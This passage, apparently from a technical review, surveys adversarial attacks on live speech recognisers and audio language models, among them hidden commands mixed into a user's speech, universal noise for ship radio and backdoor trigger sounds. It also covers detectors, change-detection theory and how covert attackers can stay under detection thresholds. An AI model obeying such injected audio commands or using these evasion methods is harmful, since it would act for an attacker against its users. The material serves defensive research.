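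An attacker can make a perturbation resemble an ordinary distortion, as AudioHijack does with room echo. Its altered speech had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB when measured against the original speech with natural echo. The best of the standard additive perturbations tested reached 22 dB.

The researchers also tested WaveGuard, a detector that distorts each input slightly and checks how much the model's output changes, since small distortions tend to break crafted sounds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, all four kinds of distortion scored below 0.6. The test may have been partly unfair to WaveGuard, which normally compares transcripts. Audio language models do not simply transcribe, so the researchers instead compared the scores the model gave to possible next words, and these proved unstable.

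Distortion also makes the attacker's job harder. Chen's group lists one attack with a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 to 18.6 dB when the audio was submitted as a file, but only 1.3 to 1.5 dB when a loudspeaker played it. At the lower ratios, the perturbation has more than 70% as much energy as the recording it is added to. But an attacker who uploads a file can simulate a room's echo without playing the perturbation through a real room.

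Defences for live audio have to cope with background noise and with distortion from rooms and telephone lines. Four of the seven malicious clips that Ranjan and colleagues' detector missed had significant background noise. Their recordings came from a studio, and they have not measured how the detector performs over telephone lines or in echoing rooms.

### Several sounds in one signal

A microphone records the sum of everything that reaches it, so two overlapping voices become a single number for each sample. In a picture, objects mostly stay apart or block one another. In a text system, software can track which characters the user typed and which came from a web page, even if the language model fails to distinguish them.

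*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixed an attacker's commands with a user's speech and played the result to 11 models that could use simulated tools. Across ten types of attack, the models followed the attacker in 49% of trials on average. The most resistant model followed the attacker in 27%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, so it may have resisted only because it was worse at following instructions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of ordinary requests and followed the attacker in 69% of trials.

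The group's defence splits the sound into two tracks, checks whether the voices differ and transcribes the weaker track to see whether it contains a command. It reduced the success rate of ultrasonic commands from 82% to 34%. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5% with background noise from stations, streets, buses or parks, but rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. The defence does not know the user's voice in advance, so it can mistake a colleague for an attacker. It is also less reliable against a recording or a good clone of the user's voice.

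Sound does give the defender some extra clues. Chen's group describes checks that distinguish a live speaker from a loudspeaker. These checks have no equivalent for images, but they work only at short range. Several microphones can also show where a sound comes from. If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, a voice from one side reaches the nearer one up to 0.29 milliseconds earlier, or nearly five samples. This would help a car or a smart speaker, unless the attacker's loudspeaker is in the same direction as the user. A telephone call usually arrives as a single mixed signal, so the defender can't measure direction.

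### What a transcript leaves out

A filter can search transcribed speech for a forbidden command or an account number, but it checks only the recogniser's transcript. If the caller says "transfer 1000" and the recogniser writes "transfer 100", an example from Ranjan's group, the filter approves the wrong sum. The group puts the delay from transcribing and then filtering at 250 to 320 milliseconds.

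Even a perfect transcript would leave out some of what the audio conveys. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) built 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but a change in the sound changes the correct action. In one, a ship asks for a routine radio check while a faint "Mayday" is audible underneath. The transcripts omitted 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds, such as the beep of a medical monitor. When the sound made a protective action necessary, a system working from the transcript still carried out the routine request 58% of the time.

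*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) checks the waveform and the transcript separately for harmful content and combines the results, because a transcript does not show that the speaker is a child or that there are screams in the background.

A model with access to the sound may not use it. The 28 systems that Mangla tested directly on audio still carried out the routine request in 41% of the protective cases. All four leading systems recognised a medical monitor in the background while a customer agreed to have the power cut off, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the required hold. Most of the voices were synthetic. An automated judge approved most of the clips but agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips that both rated, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

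The Mayday example also shows that a second voice is not always an attack. A defence that removed every second voice would protect a banking agent from a hidden command, but on a ship's radio it could silence a distress call.

### What comes from sound and what comes from streaming

| Difficulty | Still image | Typed text | Live video | Live audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is incomplete when the system decides | No | No | Yes | Yes |
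| Output takes effect at once | If the system acts on it | If the system acts on it | Often | Often |
| Earlier input affects later decisions | No | Within a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Size is a poor guide to what people notice | Partly | Does not apply | Partly | Yes |
| Ordinary distortion can hide an attack | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
| Sources mix before software receives them | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes |

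The problems in the top three rows come from having to process audio as it streams and act on it, and those in the bottom three come mostly from the nature of sound. A voicemail that nobody acts on until morning avoids the streaming problems, but it can still contain a masked perturbation, an attack disguised as room echo, or a second voice.

Text is not easy to defend either. Attackers can reword a harmful request to get past a filter, or hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads. But the filter can at least read exactly the same characters as the model.

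Live audio has both sets of problems, and they make each other worse. Room acoustics and background voices make any short stretch of sound ambiguous, so a detector needs more of it, but the deadline limits how much it can collect. When the system can wait, streaming helps the defender. Unlike a photograph, a siren that is still sounding a second later gives the detector more evidence, and the attacker has to keep up the deception.

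## Does the clock limit the attacker too?

An attacker who wants to fit a perturbation to live speech faces the same deadline as the defender, because neither can hear what has not yet been said. Carlini and Wagner had each recording in full and could adjust their perturbation until it worked, but nobody can do that to a sentence that a pilot is still speaking. By the time the attacker has worked out a perturbation for one syllable, the speaker has moved on to the next. The deadline is much less of a limit for an attacker who prepares a sound beforehand.

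### What an attacker can know in time

Xie and colleagues sort attacks on speech recognisers by how much of the utterance the attacker knows. An attacker who knows all of it can tailor the perturbation to every word, but only after the speaker has finished, which is too late for live speech. An attacker who knows none of it can play a universal perturbation at any moment, but this cannot exploit the weak points of a particular sentence. An attacker with partial knowledge hears the beginning of the utterance (the prefix), briefly computes a perturbation and plays it over the words that follow.

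Once the attacker's loudspeaker starts, its sound mixes with the speech, and the attacker can no longer hear the speaker cleanly. Xie's group therefore assumes that the attacker learns nothing more after the prefix. But the attacker can still use the prefix to infer something about what follows. After hearing "climb to flight level", for example, the attacker knows that a number comes next.

These limits apply to an attacker with a loudspeaker in the room. Someone who controls part of the digital path between microphone and recogniser can gain look-ahead as a defender does, by delaying the speech slightly, and can alter the speech before passing it on. *GhostWord* (2026), which studies recognisers that an attacker has tampered with during training, describes this as the more practical way to attack a live stream, because a person in the room cannot tell in advance when a given word will come.

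### Guessing what comes next

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, describe a trade-off for the live attacker, who learns more about an utterance by waiting but has less of it left to alter. Their software listened to one-word commands, such as "stop" and "left", and chose when to play five 0.01-second bursts of noise. At the highest volume tested, it changed the recognised word in up to 43.5% of trials. An offline attack that knew the complete word succeeded in 90.5%.

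The live attack's inability to hear upcoming audio explains little of that gap. On average, the software placed its bursts about 0.114 seconds away from the moments the offline attack would have chosen, and it was still 0.109 seconds off when it could hear the whole word before choosing. Most of the error came from imperfect imitation of the offline attack, which better training might reduce. Gong's group added the noise to the recordings digitally, so the test did not include any loss between loudspeaker and microphone.

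Two years later, *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, Columbia University, 2021) extended the idea from single words to whole sentences. Its aim was to protect people from eavesdropping software, so the "attacker" is the speaker. Every half second, a neural network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces a quiet sound to play half a second later. The network learns which sound would disrupt most of the ways the sentence could continue, without trying to predict the speech itself.

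On DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked, the network's output raised the word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%. White noise of the same amplitude raised it only to 12.8%, while an offline attack with full knowledge reached 100.9%. A conventional attack computed on the speech just heard and played over the speech that followed gave 20.5%, so a perturbation loses effectiveness quickly. Playing the network's output over a different person's speech gave 35%. The network was therefore responding to the speaker, though sound made for someone else's speech still raised the error rate considerably.

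People made only 4% more errors transcribing the disrupted speech than clean speech. Chiquier's group compares the sound to a quiet air conditioner.

In 2026, Xie's group added a prediction of the words to come. A speech recogniser transcribes the speech heard so far, a language model (Llama 3 8B) guesses how the sentence will continue, and a small network uses the sound and the text to generate a perturbation for a three-second stretch of speech. The attacker had full access to the target, Meta's open recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0. After one second of listening, the attack raised the word error rate from 2.05% to 35.6% with a perturbation 20 dB below the speech. White noise of the same strength changed the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

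The median word error rate was 93% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones, partly because three seconds cover less of a long sentence. Radio messages are often short, so the average over Xie's audiobook recordings may understate the risk to them.

### What the delay costs

The headline word error rate of 35.6% applies only if the attacker computes the perturbation instantly. Xie's group measured an average of about 0.6 seconds for the whole process on a data-centre processor, with a range of 0.56 to 0.73 seconds depending on the settings. The language model accounted for about 99% of that time. A delay of 0.5 seconds is therefore slightly too short to be realistic, and 1.0 seconds is the only delay tested that is long enough. After one second of listening, the word error rate was 16.3% with a delay of 0.5 seconds and 18.9% with a delay of 1.0 seconds, both about half the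 headline figure.

The group also tried listening for two, three and four seconds. The table shows word error rates in percent, averaged over all four times. The sound-only attack uses the same network without text.

| Delay | With predicted words | Sound only | Universal perturbation | Offline, whole utterance known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 s | 19.2 | 17.1 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
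| 1.0 s | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 12.8 |

A fair comparison between the attacks counts the computing time each one needs. The sound-only attack needs about 3 milliseconds, so a 0.5-second delay is more than enough. At that delay it reaches 17.1%, while the attack with predicted words reaches 17.0% at the one-second delay it needs. On this hardware, the language model's predictions gave the attacker almost no benefit once they had to arrive in time. A faster language model would change that, and Xie's group points out that smaller models and better software could cut the delay considerably.

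The individual results also don't follow a consistent pattern. After three seconds of listening, the error rate fell from 21.2% at a delay of 0.5 seconds to 11.3% at 1.0 seconds, but after one second of listening it rose. Differences of a few points between the columns may therefore be due to chance.

An attack that can be computed quickly may still not work live. The method in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) computes a perturbation in under 7 milliseconds, and it made a classifier mislabel 99% of clips in a collection of city sounds that includes sirens. But the method needs the complete clip. To use it on a live siren, the attacker would first have to record the siren, and by then the sound the perturbation was computed for would already have reached the car.

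### Why the offline attack was no ceiling

Without a delay, the live attack with predicted words did about twice as much damage as the offline attack that knew the whole utterance. The offline attack was not the best possible, because an attacker who knows the whole utterance could do at least as well by ignoring the later part and running the live method.

Another sign of this in the table is that the universal perturbation, made without any knowledge of the utterance, did about as much damage as the offline attack. In Chiquier's experiments, on an older recogniser, the offline attack was clearly more effective than the live one. Xie's group fairly describes its offline attack as a ceiling for only one family of methods, which leaves open how far live attackers remain from the real limit.

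A further test makes it less clear why the predicted words help. The researchers replaced the language model's guess with Wav2Vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming three seconds, which should be at least as useful. After one second of listening and with no delay, this version reached 23.5%, compared with 35.6% with guessed words. They conclude that having some text matters more than having the right text. If so, the attacker's advantage may come less from foreseeing the sentence than from how the network trains when it has text to work with. Predictable radio phrases would then help the live attacker less than one might expect.

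The attack hardly affected Whisper, whose word error rate was about 4% on clean speech and averaged 4.4% under attack. The researchers had trained the attack on other recognisers, and Whisper differs from them in several ways, including that it could use the clean speech before and after the disturbed three seconds. A live system that commits before the later speech arrives would lose part of that protection. The same attack, without retraining, produced an average word error rate of 11.3% on HuBERT, a recogniser more like Wav2Vec 2.0.

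The claim that the new attack is three times as strong as the best earlier one is also uncertain. Xie's group rebuilt Chiquier's method, trained it against Wav2Vec 2.0 and got error rates between 2% and 12%. Chiquier and colleagues had not trained the original on that recogniser, yet in their own test it raised the error rate from 3.8% to 28%. The tests differ in how they limit loudness, and Chiquier's sound covered all the speech after the first 2.5 seconds, so neither figure settles whether the claim is right.

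### Noise prepared for ship radio

These delays don't affect an attacker with a universal perturbation, who computes the noise before the speaker begins. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera et al., 2025) studies such noise with maritime radio in mind. The attacker in this study can only send recordings to the recogniser and read the transcripts. The resulting noise is a four-second series of bursts that repeats for as long as the message lasts.

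Wav2Vec 2.0 got 7.1% of words wrong on ordinary audiobook recordings. Adversarial noise raised the word error rate to 31% when its energy was limited to 30% of the speech's, to 51% with a limit of 50%, and to 67% when it could be as strong as the speech. Random noise of the kind the researchers started from made little difference. The adversarial noise was much louder than that of Xie's group, which had 1% of the speech's energy.

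The attacker did not need many recordings to prepare the noise. Noise made from a single recording produced an average word error rate of 40% on others. In the attacker's best case, it caused errors in more than a fifth of the words in over 90% of the recordings not used to make it.

Whisper again made far fewer errors than Wav2Vec 2.0, though the noise still affected it. Whisper can transcribe the same recording differently each time, so its transcripts gave the attacker little guidance. On average, noise prepared on Wav2Vec 2.0 worked better against Whisper than noise prepared on Whisper itself. So keeping a robust recogniser secret, or limiting access to it, offers only partial protection if an attacker can prepare the noise on a weaker one.

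For the maritime test, the researchers wrote 30 emergency messages in the standard phrases that ships use on the radio, and had a synthetic voice read them. Noise prepared on such messages disrupted both recognisers more than noise did in the audiobook test. The standard phrases are meant to help people understand each other, but they also make messages more alike, which helps an attacker who needs one noise to work on all of them. However, the sample was small, and the researchers added the noise digitally instead of sending it over a radio channel.

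People could hear the noise. In a test with 19 listeners, most said they understood the speech with little or no effort, and they made far fewer errors than Wav2Vec 2.0. So an officer on watch would probably still understand a distress call that the software had garbled, but might not suspect an attack, because ship radio is noisy anyway.

Reif's group also built a detector that reads only the transcript. A small network learned to tell normal transcripts from those of attacked recordings, which often contain fragments that are not real words. It judged 85.75% of transcripts correctly and caught 77.25% of the attacked ones. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that came from attacked recordings, was 93.08%. These figures imply that half the test transcripts came from attacked recordings and that the false alarm rate was just under 6%. Some of the misses may be harmless, since the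 noise did not always cause an error.

The researchers did not test the detector against an adaptive attack. They argue that it would probably still work, because the attacker cannot control which errors the noise causes, and random errors rarely form real words. But how often errors form real words depends on the recogniser. Chiquier's group found that when DeepSpeech used a language model to correct its output, it transcribed the disturbed speech as real English words, and the word error rate rose from 80.2% to 87.6%. A detector that looks for nonsense would catch less in such a transcript, and it would miss a single wrong digit in a position.

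The prepared sound does not even have to overlap with the speech. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that short segments placed before the speaker's words can stop a speech language model from producing any output. Making the segments much quieter did not significantly weaken this effect.

### Through the air

An attacker without access to the digital signal has to get the perturbation through the room and the microphone. Until about 2020, attacks on recognisers mostly worked only as files or in a room whose acoustics the attacker knew. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, produced the first attack that worked in unfamiliar rooms against Kaldi, a type of recogniser then common in industry, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. The attacker needed full knowledge of the recogniser and prepared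 the sound offline.

More recent results show that getting an exact phrase through the air is still difficult. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played attacks on a portable loudspeaker and recorded them on a laptop. The best attack took 11.5 hours to prepare, and Wav2Vec 2.0 transcribed the target phrase exactly in 4 of 10 attempts. The perturbation was still audible as noise. Hiding it better unexpectedly made the attack more reliable, but the computation needed grew so fast that Protopopov stopped before making the perturbation imperceptible.

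Causing errors of any kind is much easier. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played altered speech in a room and re-recorded it. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech treated the same way. In digital tests, the attack also affected larger versions of Whisper than the one it was prepared on, with an error rate of 53% on Whisper-large. However, the method needs the complete utterance and rebuilds all of it, so the attacker would have to replace the speaker's voice rather than add a sound to it. That could work with a recording or a relayed call, but not against someone speaking in the same room. The playback test covered only one indoor setup.

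A second sound played while someone is speaking can be just as damaging if the attacker has already tampered with the recogniser. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), a prepared trigger sound, played from a separate loudspeaker one metre from the microphone, gave the tampered recogniser a word error rate of at least 80%. The attacker does not need to hear or predict anything, but must tamper with the model before anyone installs it.

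Background noise prepared in advance can also disrupt recognisers that nobody has tampered with. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made such noise from 100 short clips and mixed it with 2,000 others before giving them to an audio language model. Under the quieter of two loudness limits, the word error rate was 28%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar loudness, a modest gain for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The researchers also tested attacks played through the air, including ones that make a voice agent obey hidden commands.

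Distance and direction also matter. Liu and colleagues, who played spoken commands over a user's voice, found that the attack generally weakened as the loudspeaker moved away from the microphone or to its side, though it could still succeed from several metres away. Many tests use conditions that are easier for the attacker. The recordings in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a dataset for studying attacks on speaker verification, were made in a soundproof studio with the loudspeaker 30 centimetres from the microphone. The researchers chose the studio to separate the effect of the equipment from that of background noise. A success rate measured there is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a ship's bridge or in a moving car.

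### Hours for one side, milliseconds for the other

The attacker can do most of the work before anyone speaks. Chiquier's group trained its network for about two days on eight graphics processors, and afterwards it needed 14 milliseconds for each half second of sound. Protopopov spent 11.5 hours on one file, more than 400,000 times the 100 milliseconds left for a defence in the voice agent example. An attacker with a universal perturbation does this work once and can then use the same noise on every message. A defence has to judge each message anew, including the harmless ones.

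The defender can also train beforehand, but the attacker can often respond to the finished defence. Chiquier's group added a noise-removing filter in front of DeepSpeech and then retrained the attack with the filter in place. The attack produced a word error rate of 47%, compared with 12% for clean speech through the same filter. They also retrained DeepSpeech itself on attacked recordings, and the attack still produced a 52.5% error rate after they adapted it to the new version. The retraining raised DeepSpeech's error rate on clean speech from 11% to 19%.

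Waiting helps the defender only against some attacks. If a perturbation covers three seconds of a longer message, as in Xie's tests, a system that can wait for the rest receives clean speech to compare with the perturbed part. The maritime noise repeats until the speaker stops, so a coastguard's software could wait for the whole message and still receive no clean speech.

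## How soon can a detector be sure, and how many false alarms will it raise?

A detector that waits for more sound makes fewer mistakes, but the attack continues while it waits. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s under the name quickest change detection. For a given limit on how often false alarms may occur, there is a shortest possible delay in detecting that a stream of measurements has changed, and a faster processor cannot reduce it.

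### The running score

Early factory control charts compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored the earlier ones. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements instead (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

Applied to audio, Page's method compares how probable each frame x would be during an attack, f₁(x), with how probable it would be in ordinary sound, f₀(x). The logarithm of that ratio is the frame's evidence, which is positive if the frame looks more like an attack. The detector keeps a running score W:

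new W = max(0, old W + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

The detector raises an alarm when its score, W, reaches a threshold. In ordinary sound the evidence is negative on average, so the score keeps falling back to its floor of zero. Once an attack begins, the evidence is positive on average and the score climbs. Without the floor, an hour of ordinary sound would push the score so low that it would take a long time to climb back up during an attack.

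The average evidence per frame during an attack is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. It is zero if attacked frames look exactly like ordinary ones, and it grows as they become more distinctive. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare,

smallest average delay in frames ≈ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the average number of frames between false alarms. The delay is an average for the worst case, meaning the least favourable starting moment and preceding sound. Lorden also showed that Page's method comes close to this limit. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, this was the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem.

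To keep false alarms γ frames apart, the detector must collect about ln(γ) units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each attacked frame supplies D units on average. At 100 frames a second, one false alarm a day means one in 8,640,000 frames, so ln(γ) is about 16. If each attacked frame supplies 0.5 units, detection takes 32 frames, or about 0.3 seconds. At 0.05 units per frame, it takes about 3.2 seconds.

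| Average time between false alarms | Evidence needed | Delay at 0.5 units per frame | Delay at 0.05 units per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12.8 | 0.26 s | 2.6 s |
| One day | 16.0 | 0.32 s | 3.2 s |
| One year | 21.9 | 0.44 s | 4.4 s |

Cutting false alarms from one an hour to one a year lengthens the detection delay by only 71%, while an attack a tenth as distinctive takes ten times as long to detect. A designer therefore gains more from finding a measurement that better separates attacks from ordinary sound than from adjusting the threshold.

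A delay of 0.3 seconds would fit the siren detector's time budget, but 3.2 seconds would not. A readback check could probably tolerate the longer delay. The voice agent in the earlier example has 100 milliseconds to spare after the caller stops talking. At 0.05 units per frame, its detector would typically catch only hostile sound that began at least three seconds before the caller stopped talking.

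### What the formula assumes

The simple formula assumes that frames are independent, but audio frames aren't, because they overlap and speech changes slowly. If only one frame in three brought new evidence, the 0.3-second delay would become about one second. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of the theory for dependent data, in which the detector scores each frame given all the earlier ones. The delay formula has the same form, but the detector needs a good model of how ordinary sound continues from one frame to the next.

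The formula also assumes that the defender knows what an attack looks like. A common remedy is to define a family of possible attacks and, at each step, score the sound against whichever member fits best. Lorden showed that, for certain families, this adds almost no delay when false alarms are rare. However, the detector can no longer use the simple update and has to store past sound. An attack outside the family may produce negative evidence on average, so the score does not build up.

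A guarantee on false alarms also depends on ordinary sound staying the same. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when normal data drift, though in radio signals rather than sound. Its detector checks whether the radio hardware behind a ship's automatic identification signal matches the ship named in the signal, and it adds up evidence over successive transmissions with a variant of Page's score. At one threshold, the theory guaranteed at least 21,000 transmissions between false alarms, but the measured figure was about 108 on recordings made ten or more days after the detector had learned the ships' signals. A threshold more than three times as high raised the theoretical figure above 100 trillion, but the measured one only to 433.

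The group reset the threshold using recent genuine traffic, with no examples of attacks. False alarms fell from 20.9% of test streams to 5.3%, and the detector still caught 88.8% of unknown transmitters. An audio detector would probably need similar maintenance, since a new microphone or telephone codec also changes the ordinary sound it receives.

### How an attacker buys time

An attacker can make the signal less distinctive. In the simplest case, the detector measures one quantity that follows a bell curve, and the attack shifts its average. If the shift is measured in standard deviations, D is half its square. A shift of one standard deviation gives the 0.5 units in the table, and a shift of about a third gives 0.05. Halving the shift makes detection take four times as long. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small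 to pick out by eye. A method related to Page's took about 500 measurements to detect the rise, which would be five seconds at 100 frames a second.

The attack can also end before the score reaches the threshold. If the detector is limited to one false alarm a day, a three-second attack will usually go undetected if it raises the score by less than about 0.053 units per frame. For a half-second attack, that figure is six times as high.

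*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses the extreme case of an attacker who knows the detector's false alarm limit and keeps the data so close to normal that D shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. The shortest possible detection delay then grows in proportion to γ rather than log γ. For Gaussian data with D equal to 1/γ, the paper's formula gives a delay of about 46% of the average time between false alarms, or about 11 hours for a detector that averages one false alarm a day.

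Such an attack would shift the detector's measurement by about a two-thousandth of a standard deviation. A change that small would almost certainly not alter a transcript if the measurement captured everything that matters to the recogniser. But a detector measures only some features of the sound, and an attacker who knows which ones can keep those nearly normal and change the others instead. The theory does not rule this out, because D describes only what the detector measures.

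### Measured delays in audio and text

Few audio studies report the detection delay that the theory describes. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) presents a system that scores phone calls for fraud while they are in progress. The system runs faster than real time, but the paper leaves the delay between the start of a fraud and the alarm for future work. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that errors in detecting synthetic speech generally rise as clips get shorter or noisier, as the theory would suggest. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), a system for locating fake passages misplaced their boundaries by about 3.5 seconds.

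Software that detects when a speaker has finished has a similar problem, because deciding too early interrupts the speaker. The detector in *Less can be More* (2026) decides only after eight consecutive frames agree, which takes 320 milliseconds. Requiring agreement is a crude way to accumulate evidence. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of frames at 100 frames a second, requiring two flagged frames in a row would cut false alarms from 86,400 a day to about 860, provided the errors were independent. Neighbouring frames tend to be wrong together, so the real improvement would be smaller.

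Researchers have measured the delay more carefully for text that a language model is producing. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tests detectors that try to detect when a model starts making unsupported claims. Itkin allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about one per answer. At that rate, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught the change in less than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens when they did. If each miss counts as the longest possible delay, the average rises to 56–66 tokens.

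Itkin traces most of the gap to the quality of the evidence. The features carried an estimated 3.5 units per token, but the detector's score captured only 0.78. Replacing a simple scoring model with a better one cut the delay from 31 tokens to 18, and accumulating evidence over time cut only another 4 or 5 tokens.

The same approach can catch hostile input. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies Page's score to a language model's uncertainty about each next token, which tends to rise when a prompt contains attacker-optimised text. On one model, the score separated hostile from harmless prompts at 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. About 80% of its alarms came inside the hostile passage, compared with 17% to 46% for a method that scored fixed windows. Lorden's guarantee does not apply because uncertainty is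 not a likelihood ratio, so the evidence for the method is these tests. *SafeDream* (2026) accumulates the score over the turns of a conversation to catch attacks in which no single turn looks very suspicious.

A detector can also gain time by predicting what comes next. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to estimate from a partial answer how harmful its likely continuations would be. The model flagged 92.6% of harmful answers by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, flagged another 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of harmless answers chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. Prediction may work for spoken commands, whose first words often hint at the rest, but probably not for noise.

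### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The guard model that Ranjan and colleagues tested caught 97.7% of hostile clips and flagged 0.15% of harmless ones. Nobody has published a reliable rate of hostile clips for live systems, but suppose it is one in 10,000. Among a million clips, the guard would catch about 98 of the 100 hostile ones and flag about 1,500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

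In the test, 99.7% of alarms were real because nearly a third of the clips were hostile. The guard is equally accurate in both cases, and only the mix of clips differs.

If one clip in 10,000 is hostile, a detector needs about 9.2 units of evidence on the running score (the natural logarithm of 10,000) before an attack is as likely as not, and a flag from this guard supplies about 6.5. If an alarm also required a flag from a second check with the same accuracy, nearly 98% of alarms would be real, provided the two checks made mistakes independently. They might not, because accents and overlapping speech could confuse both. The one harmless clip that the guard flagged contained a non-native accent and two people talking over each other, which are common on radio and telephone lines.

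The average clip lasted eight seconds, so a channel that carried speech all day would produce 10,800 clips. At the same rates, it would have about one attack and 16 false alarms a day. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) limited its wake-word detector to one false alarm every two hours, or 12 a day. A false alarm that blocks a radio message may be more serious than one that wakes a phone.

Weaker detectors raise far more false alarms. *SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that screens phone calls for synthetic speech and can log a call, challenge the caller or drop the call. Its equal error rate is 5.05%, meaning that at one setting it misses 5.05% of fakes and wrongly flags 5.05% of genuine speech. If one call in 10,000 were fake, the system at that setting would flag over 500 genuine callers for each fake it caught. Logging those calls would do little harm, but dropping them would make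 the phone line unreliable.

### How little a small test establishes

The 0.15% false alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 647 harmless clips, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.004% to 0.86%. If one clip in 10,000 is hostile, anywhere from about 1% to about 70% of alarms could be real.

The detection rate is also uncertain, but this matters less. The detector missed 7 of 300 hostile clips, which is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 95% to 99%, and the share of alarms that are real would hardly change across that range. That rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, though. Another detector, discussed in a later section, caught fewer attacks once the attacker adapted to it.

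| Share of clips that are hostile | Real alarms if 0.15% of harmless clips are flagged | Real alarms if 0.86% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Ranjan's group also reports that, at a stricter threshold, the guard flagged none of the 647 harmless clips and caught 94.4% of the hostile ones. The true false alarm rate could still be nearly 0.5%, by the rule of thumb that if a test of n clips produces no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

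The same rule gives the test size a designer needs. If one clip in 10,000 is an attack, the false alarm rate must be about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be real. Establishing that rate takes around 30,000 harmless clips with no false alarms, or 67 hours of audio at eight seconds a clip. The clips must also come from the channel the detector will guard, because the statistical range accounts only for chance variation in which clips were sampled.

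### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

In a control room, a person has to deal with each alarm. In laboratory experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, most people responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. If controllers did the same with an alarm that is right 6% of the time, they would ignore nearly all the real attacks.

Operators may also switch off an alarm that sounds falsely too often. In 1997, a Korean Air jet flew into a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. A ground system should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over almost all of the surrounding area because of nuisance alarms. American investigators listed that decision among the contributing causes. An attacker could try to get a detector switched off by triggering it repeatedly.

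Experienced controllers do not always behave this way. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, at American control centres. Nearly half were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

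Controllers can check a conflict alert by looking at the radar display, which may explain the difference. An alert about adversarial audio is harder to check, because the perturbation may be inaudible and the message may sound normal when replayed. The alert is more useful if it identifies something a person can verify quickly. A controller who learns that the software's transcript of an altitude is in doubt can ask the pilot to repeat it, which takes a few seconds whether or not there was an attack.

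## Which defences are fast enough to run on every input, and do they hold?

Most light defences are fast enough to run on every input, but few hold against an attacker who knows about them. A light defence adds at most a few extra transcriptions (passes) of the same sound, and some add none.

Results also depend on the strength of the test attack. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) attacked a compact version of Whisper large-v3 with single-step perturbations. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, the word error rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.8%. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) refined its perturbations over 200 steps. At 35 dB, with a tenth of the perturbation energy, the error rate of the largest Whisper model then available rose from 1.6% to 45%. The two models differ, but a useless defence could still look good if tested only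 against the weaker attack.

### Distort the sound and compare transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects attacks on speech recognisers by exploiting the fragility of crafted sounds. The recogniser transcribes the audio as received and then a distorted copy. The detector flags the audio if too large a share of the letters would have to change to turn one transcript into the other.

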